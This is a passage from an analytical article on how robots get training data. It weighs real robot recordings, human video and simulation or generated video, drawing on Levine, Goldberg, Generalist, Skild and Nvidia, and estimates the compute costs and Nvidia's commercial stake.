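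Levine expects the same. If a million robots worked eight hours a day, they would record Goldberg's 100,000 years of data in under four months. Levine said the problem would then be deciding how much of it to throw away.

Much of this data would probably be thrown away. Levine thinks a model may have little left to learn from a very repetitive task after a few hours. He borrows the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from child psychology, meaning tasks just beyond what the learner can already do. The best jobs for a robot are therefore those it does fairly well but sometimes gets wrong, because it can learn from its mistakes.

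People can correct those mistakes in several ways. If the robot fumbles a grasp, an operator can take control and show it the right movement. If it puts a plate in the dishwasher instead of the drying rack, someone can tell it where the plate goes. Some of Physical Intelligence's models write out their next step before acting, so a person can watch the video afterwards and type the correct step, without teleoperation. A robot with good basic skills can therefore learn from cheaper data than one that still needs to be shown how to move.

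The company's deployments are still small. One of its robots has assembled boxes at a chocolate factory across the street, and another makes coffee for staff who order it on Slack. Levine calls these deployments experiments. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics startup Skild AI, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" to Understanding AI: robots must do useful work before they can collect good data from customers, but they need a lot of data to become useful. Simulation and human video could get them started, even if real experience matters more later.

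Digital Today reports that at a media briefing on the day of the keynote, Nvidia argued that data from robots at work also misses situations. Experience with self-driving cars gives this some support. In an April response to the GTC announcements, the analyst firm ABI Research argues that after more than a decade of recording, real driving data still can't cover all the rare events that matter for safety.

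Levine agrees that rare events are a serious problem. In one of his company's tests, a robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away dirty. He calls this a lack of common sense, and hopes that methods from language models will help. ABI Research likewise points to models that reason about unfamiliar situations. A robot that understands why a dropped plate is dirty doesn't need a recording or simulation of every way to drop one.

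### Goldberg's working robots

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), Goldberg objects to simulation mainly because tiny changes in friction and in the shape of materials during contact are extremely hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He told The Robot Report in September 2025 that for useful work with the hands, "simulation doesn't seem to work".

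Later results show that this claim is too sweeping. Ma and colleagues' simulation-trained policies, for example, could fit pegs into very tight holes when the robot could sense force. Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the MolmoBot project, told Understanding AI at GTC that his team had bet on overcoming the gap with "large amounts of diversity in simulation". This worked for picking up and placing rigid objects, but most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic than Krishna and Pathak, who hold similar views.

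The newsletter also describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail. With carefully designed rewards, training took 50 hours, and the robot learned an awkward grip that probably wouldn't work in reality, partly because the simulator modeled friction incorrectly. With 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours and the technique was better. Current methods are much stronger, but reinforcement learning still works best when the robot can already succeed some of the time.

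Goldberg also doubts that people can record enough demonstrations. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said a robot hand may have about 20 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. If each had only ten settings, the hand could take 10²⁰ poses. A language model, by comparison, chooses each word from a vocabulary of perhaps 20,000.

These numbers aren't conclusive. There are about 10⁸⁶ ways to combine 20 words from that vocabulary, and language models have been trained on almost none of them. The models can still write because people use only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Useful hand movements may also be a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

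Goldberg proposes building robots that customers will pay for now, using what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide the robot's job into modules, such as finding an object, planning a path and calculating the joint angles that put the gripper in the right place. They can test each module separately and use learned models where those work better. Once the robot is reliable enough to sell, it collects data at work. The company uses the data to improve the robot and teach it related skills, which makes it useful to more customers and brings in more data.

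He gives two examples:

- **Waymo** runs robot taxis in several American cities. When a car meets an unfamiliar situation, a person can log in remotely to guide it. Waymo uses the data from these trips to improve the cars and add skills such as merging on highways.
- **Ambi Robotics**, Goldberg's own company, collected its 22 years of data over four years, while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is about seven seconds per package. Ambi used the data to help develop a machine that stacks packages, which Goldberg considers a very different task from sorting.

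Both companies show that robots can earn enough to pay for their own data collection, but it is less clear that the data will lead to a general-purpose robot. A parcel sorter handles varied objects, but it makes similar movements in the same place all day, so Levine's point about repetitive work applies. Goldberg acknowledges that most factory robots are too repetitive to produce useful data, and suggests expanding gradually from one skill to the next. Sorting and stacking parcels is one such step, but it is still far from cooking or folding laundry.

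Goldberg accepts the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that general methods which learn from data eventually beat hand-designed ones, and he doesn't claim that conventional engineering will always be needed. He and Levine disagree largely about timing. In September 2025, Goldberg said humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years. The same month, Levine gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*.

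### The debate over data and models

Goldberg also moderated a debate at ICRA in May 2025 on whether data will "solve" robotics. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a summary in *Science Robotics* that August. The speakers mainly compared learning from data with using mathematical models of the robot and its surroundings, rather than real data with synthetic data.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus of MIT said physics gives clean models of controlled environments, but that the models' assumptions "collapse" outside them. Her laboratory records volunteers chopping vegetables and pouring liquids in a kitchen, using sensors that capture their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, showed a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to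 recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program.

Leslie Kaelbling of MIT answered that without models, engineers risk building systems "that work, until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland warned that real data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that data alone can't fully capture what we know about motion and force from physics and biology. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining data with models, because robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

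Nvidia's approach draws on both sides. A physics simulator is built from the kind of equations that Kaelbling's side defends, and developers use it to produce data for the kind of learning that Rus and Tedrake favour. But Rus said that models based on first principles can't capture tasks such as folding laundry. If she is right, a physics simulator can't produce good training data for those tasks, and a world model would have to learn them from recordings.

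Tedrake said afterwards that robotics will probably need both data and models, but that which should lead "remains unsettled".

### What companies collect

The companies' choices show what they believe, though not whether they are right. Physical Intelligence has stayed closest to Levine's position. He told Automated that the company's robot recordings, and those of a few competitors, would now far exceed anything researchers could assemble from open datasets. His talk at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, was about robots that keep improving from their own experience on the job.

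Generalist also puts real data first, but most of it comes from people. After pretraining on its half a million hours of wearable recordings, its GEN-1 model needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist compared the results with those of its earlier model, GEN-0:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
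| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

In the first two columns, pretraining on real human data raised the average from 19% to 64%. The jump to 99% is harder to interpret, because GEN-1 also used more computing power, reinforcement learning and other new techniques. The company says that some other tasks don't reach 99%, and that some would need an even higher rate to be useful.

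Generalist presents GEN-1 as proof that a model can master tasks without large teleoperation or simulation datasets. This supports using real-world data in general, but not Levine's preference for robot data. His essay counts human video and handheld grippers as substitutes for robot data, and sensors worn by people seem to belong in that group.

GEN-1.5, which Generalist released in August 2026, can learn from one or a few demonstrations, according to 智东西's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026). In one example, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot held the banana sideways against the table and used it to sweep, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026). This single success doesn't show how often such improvisation works.

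Skild, by contrast, started with simulation. It trained a policy for a four-legged robot in a simulator for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the real robot kept walking after engineers sawed its legs in half. Pathak argues that a model trained on enough simulated environments and robot bodies will learn to adapt to the real world too. But Skild also uses human data. According to Understanding AI, Skild's S1 model, released in August 2026, was impressive at learning new tasks from people.

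Both companies work with Nvidia. At GTC, Nvidia said that Skild uses Cosmos to generate data and Isaac to test its policies, and that Generalist is using Cosmos to explore synthetic data. Skild is also working with Foxconn on assembly for Nvidia's Blackwell production lines. In June 2026, Nvidia joined a $400 million investment in Generalist at a $2 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation*). Generalist evidently thinks synthetic data is worth trying even though it has a huge store of recordings, and Nvidia is willing to fund a company whose results come from real data.

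OpenAI may be betting that robots need less specialised training of any kind. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company moved its robotics researchers to other teams in November 2026, as its general-purpose models began to run robots. GPT-6 Astra's score on RoboLab gives this view some support. But the model was slow to choose each action and did badly when Yang and colleagues used it to generate demonstrations, so general models may be ready to plan a robot's work before they can control its fingers.

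### Responses to GTC, and Nvidia's reply

In its April response, ABI Research found "little evidence of large-scale, revenue-generating deployments" built on GR00T or Cosmos, and said that most use was in research, pilots and narrow demonstrations. It blamed unclear business models, weak support networks and uncertain returns as well as technical problems, and better training data would solve only some of these.

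In a commentary written with the help of the AI search tool Perplexity the day after the keynote, Shimabukuro (2026) contrasted Huang's optimism with the views of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks had argued in late 2025 that robots' dexterity would remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands until at least the mid-2030s, and that systems relying heavily on vision need a better understanding of touch. The criticism about touch also applies to real data, because video doesn't capture touch and many teleoperation systems give the operator no sense of it.

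Nvidia's researchers would reply that they never proposed doing without real data. The Decoder reported that the data pyramid they presented in October 2025 had real recordings at the top. A March 2026 Nvidia blog post quoted Rev Lebaredian, the company's vice president of simulation technologies, as saying that the new tools transform "compute into the high-quality data" robots need, but those tools also start from real recordings.

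Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, puts more weight on real data. In a talk summarised by the data company Daft, he compares the ideal way to collect data to Tesla's, in which drivers contribute it without noticing. He thinks wearable devices are better than teleoperation but still cumbersome, and prefers egocentric (first-person) video. Teleoperation made up less than 0.1% of the data in Nvidia's EgoScale project. Fan agrees with Levine that real-world experience should come first, but wants to get it from people.

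Almost everyone in the dispute combines several sources:

| Who | Main source | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| Levine | Real robots | Simulation and human video |
| Goldberg | Robots at work, started with conventional engineering | More learning as the data grows |
| Generalist | People wearing sensors | About an hour of robot data per task |
| Skild | Simulation | Human data and work with manufacturers |
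| Nvidia's GR00T 2 | Egocentric video | Teleoperation and handheld grippers |
| Embo | Internet video | Practice in a world model and data from its own robots |

Embo, which launched on 23 November 2026 with $110 million from investors including Nvidia, comes closest to the approach described in the keynote. Embo (2026) argues that demonstrations can't cover every situation, so its robots will practise in scenes that a world model generates. But it also plans to train on data collected by its own fleet of humanoids.

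The practical disagreement is over whether a company whose model fails on unfamiliar tasks should spend next on more robots and operators, more video of people, or more processors. Levine would start with the robots. Kareer and colleagues' results suggest that doing so could also make the video more useful, but nobody has compared the three choices at equal cost.

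## What the approach means for compute demand

A company that follows Nvidia's approach pays for computing at five stages: training a world model, generating and filtering data, training a policy, testing it, and running it on robots. A company that relies on teleoperation can skip the first two. Whether the extra computing costs less than hiring operators depends mostly on how much an hour of synthetic data improves the robot's performance, which researchers know less about than they do about the costs.

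### Where the computing goes

Nvidia used about 50,000 H100 GPU-hours to pretrain GR00T N1, with up to 1,024 GPUs running at once, according to the paper *GR00T N1*. Generating the model's 827 hours of synthetic video took about 105,000 GPU-hours on the L40, a less powerful GPU. If an H100 costs twice as much to rent as an L40, generating the video cost about as much as pretraining the model, though the video made up only a tenth of the hours of data the model trained on.

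Physics simulation needs much less computing than generating video. The Allen Institute for AI used about 6,500 GPU-hours to make MolmoBot's 5,704 hours of data, or 1.1 GPU-hours per hour of data. Nvidia's generated video took 127 GPU-hours per hour, more than 100 times as much.

| Stage | Example | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| Generating video | GR00T N1, 827 hours | About 105,000 L40 hours |
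| Simulating trajectories | MolmoBot, 5,704 hours | About 6,500 GPU-hours |
| Pretraining a policy | GR00T N1 | About 50,000 H100 hours |
| Fine-tuning a policy | GR00T 2 | Half an hour on one RTX 5090 |
| Testing in a world model | RoboWorld, eight policies | About 100 H100 hours |
| Running a VLA | GR00T N1 | 0.064 seconds on an L40 for 16 commands |
| Running a world action model | DreamZero | 0.15 seconds on GB200 processors for 48 commands |

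Training the world model is probably the largest single expense. The larger version of Cosmos 3 has about 29 times as many parameters as GR00T N1. But Nvidia has already paid for that training, and anyone can download the trained model.

Running the policy takes little computing per command, but every robot has to do it all day. If 1,000 robots each kept one processor busy for eight hours a day, in less than three weeks they would use as many processor-hours as Nvidia used for GR00T N1's pretraining and generated video together. The comparison is rough because a robot's onboard processor is weaker than an H100. But if robots sell in large numbers, running them could easily become the biggest use of computing, whether they learned from synthetic data or from operators.

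### The cost of replacing an hour of teleoperation

The cost of replacing one hour of real data with synthetic data is

cost = g·p / (y·w)

where g is the number of GPU-hours needed to generate an hour of data, p is the price of a GPU-hour, y is the share of the data that passes the filter, and w is the number of real hours that one accepted synthetic hour is worth. If 50 synthetic hours help as much as one real hour, w is 1/50. Synthetic data is the cheaper choice when this cost is below C, the cost of an hour of usable teleoperation.

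Working through an example requires some assumptions:

- **GPU price (p):** $2 an hour for any GPU. MolmoBot's developers put their data at $2 to $5 per hour, which implies a GPU price of about $1.75 to $4.40. Prices also move. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, finance chief Colette Kress said that the price of renting an H100 had risen 20% since the start of the year.
- **Teleoperation (C):** $90 per usable hour. This assumes that an hour of an operator's time costs $30, including a share of the robot, and that it yields 20 minutes of usable data, as MolmoBot's developers also assumed.
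- **Share accepted (y):** 1 for both methods. MolmoBot's GPU-hours should already include failed attempts, and Nvidia seems to have kept its rejected clips by giving them new captions.

An hour of simulated data then costs about $2.30 and an hour of generated video $254. The table compares the cost of replacing one real hour at different values of w with $90 for teleoperation.

| Synthetic hours worth one real hour | Physics simulator | Generated video |
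|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $254 |
| 12 | $27 | $3,000 |
| 48 | $109 | $12,200 |
| 150 | $342 | $38,100 |
| 500 | $1,140 | $127,000 |

The one-to-one rate comes from Yang and colleagues' copied room, the next two from Wei and colleagues' block-pushing task, and the last two from DreamGen's generated video. All five rates compare numbers of demonstrations, so applying them to hours assumes that real and synthetic demonstrations last about equally long.

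At these prices, simulation is cheaper than teleoperation as long as one real hour is worth less than about 39 simulated ones. Some of the rates from the block-pushing task are above that figure and some are below it. Generated video costs more than teleoperation in every row, even if it is as useful as real data. For the price of GR00T N1's 827 hours of video, operators could have recorded about 2,300 usable hours. Even if an L40 costs $1 an hour, they could have recorded nearly 1,200.

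The cost of generating video would have to fall by a factor of almost three to match teleoperation at a ratio of one to one, and by a factor of more than 400 at 150 to one. The larger reduction is far beyond what software improvements have delivered so far. Ye and colleagues made DreamZero 38 times as fast, partly by using newer processors.

An hour of synthetic data is worth between 1/500 of an hour of real data and a full hour, and a developer can find the value only by training several policies and testing them on a robot. The other inputs matter less. The GPU price implied by MolmoBot's costs varies by a factor of 2.5. Success rates in the simulation experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues ranged from 25% to 76%, a factor of three. The computing needed per hour of data differs enormously between simulation and video, but a developer can measure it in an afternoon.

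Yang and colleagues' experiment shows that, even with a single system, the answer depends on how useful the simulated demonstrations are. Their eight GPUs produced demonstrations 1.8 times as fast as people did, so 4.4 GPU-hours replaced one hour of an operator's work. At the assumed prices, that is about $9 of computing instead of $30 of labour. Simulation is therefore cheaper as long as a simulated demonstration is worth more than 0.3 of a real one. It was worth nearly a whole one in the room they had copied, but it might be worth less than 0.3 in a room that nobody had copied, and recording would then be cheaper.

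The formula leaves out one-time setup, such as the $23 and seven hours an AI agent needed to build the simulated room. Setup hardly matters when a company makes 800 demonstrations per task, but it might matter if the company needs only 20.

Teleoperation can also cost more than $90 per hour of useful data when the event being recorded is rare. A robot might spill boiling water once in several thousand hours of work, so recording many real spills would take a very long time, and staging them would be dangerous. Generated video of spills would be a bargain at $254 an hour if it were accurate. The keynote's argument about edge cases is strongest here. But the inverse dynamics model that supplies the commands was probably trained on few recordings of spills, so its commands are most likely to be wrong in these cases.

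### How much synthetic data to buy

A company also has to decide when to stop generating, because each additional synthetic hour is worth less than the one before. Wei and colleagues' power law gives a rule for this. In their experiment, prediction error fell in proportion to S^(−0.332) · R^(−0.397), where S and R are the amounts of simulated and real data. If c is the price of a simulated hour and C the price of a real one, a fixed budget reduces the error most when

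(c·S) / (C·R) = 0.332 / 0.397 ≈ 0.84

The left side is the money spent on simulation divided by the money spent on recording. The company should therefore spend 84 cents on simulated data for every dollar it spends on real data, whatever the prices are. At $2.30 an hour for simulation and $90 an hour for recording, that is about 33 simulated hours for each real one. If the price of computing halves, the company should generate twice as much simulated data and keep spending the same amount on operators.

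If this law held generally, cheaper GPUs would increase the amount of synthetic data, but recording robot data would always remain worthwhile. The market for computing would not shrink either, because simulation would still take about 46% of the budget. But the law comes from one simulated task and describes prediction error. Success rates levelled off before prediction error did, so a company that cares about completed tasks should probably stop generating data sooner than the law implies.

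### What could raise or lower demand

The largest increase would come from letting robots practise inside world models, because reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts and the model would have to generate video for all of them. *Cosmos 3* gives this as a long-term goal, with the model generating whole training environments as well as recordings. Embo plans to train its robots in a similar way.

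Isaac Lab's fastest published run produced roughly 1,900 seconds of robot experience per second on each GPU, if each step covered a sixtieth of a second. The video model behind GR00T N1 needed two minutes to generate one second of video. Practising in the video model would therefore take over 200,000 times as much GPU time for the same amount of experience. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Isaac Lab robot had no cameras and newer video models are faster. But even if video generation became 1,000 times as fast, the gap would still be more than 200-fold.

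Testing could also use a lot of computing. Estimating a success rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 trials. If each lasted 80 seconds, as in DreamDojo's fruit-packing test, a world model would generate 213 hours of video. At GR00T N1's rate, that would take 27,000 GPU-hours, over half as many as the policy's pretraining used. RoboWorld's test of eight policies needed only about 100 GPU-hours, so newer systems already need much less computing. Developers may respond by testing every checkpoint instead of only the final one.

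World action models increase the computing needed on the robot itself. Even the faster version of DreamZero runs on data-centre processors, so a robot needs either a connection to a data centre or a smaller model. GR00T 2's lighter version fits on the robot's own computer.

Some advances reduce the approach's demand for compute. Developers can distil a large generator by training a smaller or faster network to imitate it. Physics simulation is also getting faster, as Isaac Lab 3.0 showed.

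Open models probably save the most computing. If 1,000 companies each pretrained a model the size of GR00T N1, they would use 50 million H100 hours in total. If one company pretrained the model and the others each fine-tuned it for 100 tasks, at half an hour per task, they would use about 100,000 GPU-hours, more than 99% less. The companies would save even more if each task needed only a few demonstrations, because they would have little reason to generate data.

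Greater efficiency doesn't always reduce total demand, since people may find more uses for something that becomes cheaper. Language models are an example. In the May call, Nvidia said software improvements had cut the cost of producing text on its GB300 systems by 60% in six months. It also reported the rise in H100 rents and said prices for the even older A100 were up nearly 15%. Demand for computing evidently grew faster than efficiency gains could free up capacity. Robotics may differ, because cheaper training creates little new demand until robots are good enough to sell.

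### Nvidia's stake in the argument

Nvidia's sales to robotics are growing but are a small part of its business. The company reported $6 billion in revenue from physical AI for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to The Energy Mag. In May, Nvidia said the total for the previous 12 months had passed $9 billion. The Wall Street Journal put revenue from robots, cars and drones at about $10 billion a year, out of roughly $303 billion in total, according to an August newsletter post, *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

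Nvidia's revenue for the four quarters to July 2026 adds up to $303.0 billion, which confirms the second number. That total is already out of date, because in November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the latest quarter, raising the four-quarter total to about $362 billion. Physical AI accounted for 3.3% of revenue in the earlier comparison, and its revenue would have had to reach about $12 billion to keep that share.

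The jump from $6 billion to $9 billion is surprisingly fast. The two 12-month periods overlap by nine months, so physical AI revenue in the quarter to April 2026 would have to be about $3 billion higher than a year earlier, an increase equal to half of the previous fiscal year's total. Sales may have surged, or Nvidia, which introduced new reporting categories in the same call, may have started to count more of its sales as physical AI.

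The totals also don't show what customers bought. Nvidia's automotive revenue was $592 million in the quarter to October 2025, or about $2.4 billion a year at that rate, so most of the $6 billion must have come from elsewhere. The remainder may include sales of data-centre GPUs that car and robot makers use for training and simulation. The "compute is data" approach would increase those sales most, but the published figures don't separate them from sales of the chips inside the machines.

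Huang expected physical AI revenue to grow tenfold within a decade, Parekh reports. At an event in July, he pointed out that AI can already produce realistic clips of people lifting a glass, and asked why it couldn't make a robot do it too. Tenfold growth in ten years is about 26% a year. Nvidia's total revenue grew much faster, by 103% year on year in the quarter to October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Tenfold growth would bring physical AI to about $100 billion a year, slightly less than Nvidia's data-centre business earned in that quarter alone.

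Goldberg's 100,000-year gap shows how much the choice of method matters to Nvidia. Filling it with simulated data at MolmoBot's rate would take about a billion GPU-hours, or $2 billion at the assumed price. That is a large sum for a robotics company but less than two days of Nvidia's current revenue. Filling it with video at GR00T N1's rate would take 111 billion GPU-hours, equivalent to running 12.7 million GPUs for a year, and cost about $223 billion. Both estimates assume that a synthetic hour is as good as a real one. Teleoperation would cost only about $79 billion at $90 an hour, so the video method would have to become much cheaper before it could create demand on that scale.

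Nvidia benefits if robotics companies accept its argument. A company that relies on teleoperation needs two of the three computers that Huang described in the Nvidia keynote, the one for training and the one inside the robot. Synthetic data gives it a reason to buy the third. But Nvidia also earns money from real data. Someone who collects 400,000 hours of human video needs GPUs to label it and train on it, as Nvidia did for GR00T 2. Nvidia benefits mainly when people train large models and put them in robots, and synthetic data is one way to help them do that.

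This is a good reason to check Nvidia's results, but it doesn't make them wrong. Some of the best evidence for simulation comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which doesn't sell processors. Nvidia's researchers have also published results that don't support the slogan, such as the small gains from synthetic clips in Cosmos 3.

Commercial interest may influence which experiments a company runs. A useful test would give one team $100,000 for operators and a second team the same amount for GPUs, then compare their robots on tasks that neither team had seen. Nvidia could easily afford this. If the robots trained on synthetic data did better, that result would be more persuasive than a figure for how many trajectories a GPU can generate in an hour.

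In the keynote, Huang said Nvidia's large installed base of GPUs attracts developers, whose work opens new markets and leads to more GPU sales. Parekh sees the same strategy in robotics, where Nvidia gives away its open models, GR00T and Cosmos, and sells the computers that run them. Nvidia has also invested in robotics companies including Figure AI, Skild AI, Field AI and Neura Robotics. These companies may spend some of that money on Nvidia GPUs, so sales to them are weaker evidence of demand than sales to factories that pay for robots out of their own profits.

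### Who can afford the computing

A university laboratory with eight GPUs could make a dataset like MolmoBot's in about 34 days if its GPUs were as fast as those the Allen Institute used. Pretraining a model like GR00T N1 on eight H100s would take more than eight months, and generating its synthetic video on eight L40s would take a year and a half. Simulation is therefore practical for many researchers, while generating video on this scale requires renting far more GPUs for a short time; Nvidia used 3,600.

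None of this is very expensive for a well-funded startup. At $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining GR00T N1 and generating its video would cost about $310,000, less than a thousandth of the $400 million that Generalist raised in June. That estimate covers only the final runs, not failed experiments, salaries or the world model. Training something like Cosmos 3 or gathering 400,000 hours of human video is a much bigger undertaking that few organisations are likely to attempt.

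Smaller companies will mostly build on models that others release. Nvidia's licence for Cosmos 3 covers the code, the trained models and the synthetic datasets, so a laboratory can adapt the system without paying for its pretraining. But many companies may then depend on the same few models. If Cosmos 3 simulates the way wet glass slips incorrectly, for example, every company that generates data with it could teach its robots the same mistake. Real recordings from different workplaces are less likely to share such a flaw.

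Access also depends on where a company is. According to Parekh, China makes 97% of the humanoids shipped worldwide, but the American government bars Nvidia from selling its most powerful AI chips there. Nvidia can still sell the chips that go inside robots. In May, Nvidia said it had not sold any H200 data-centre GPUs in China, even though Washington had approved licences for them. In its outlook for the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia again assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

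Chinese robot makers therefore have more reason to rely on operators. If an operator and robot cost $10 an hour instead of $30, simulation stops being cheaper when replacing one real hour takes about 13 simulated hours, instead of 39. More expensive GPUs would lower that threshold further. Nvidia has already benefited from such companies' recordings, since AgiBot's dataset supplied 60% of the real robot data used to train GR00T N1.
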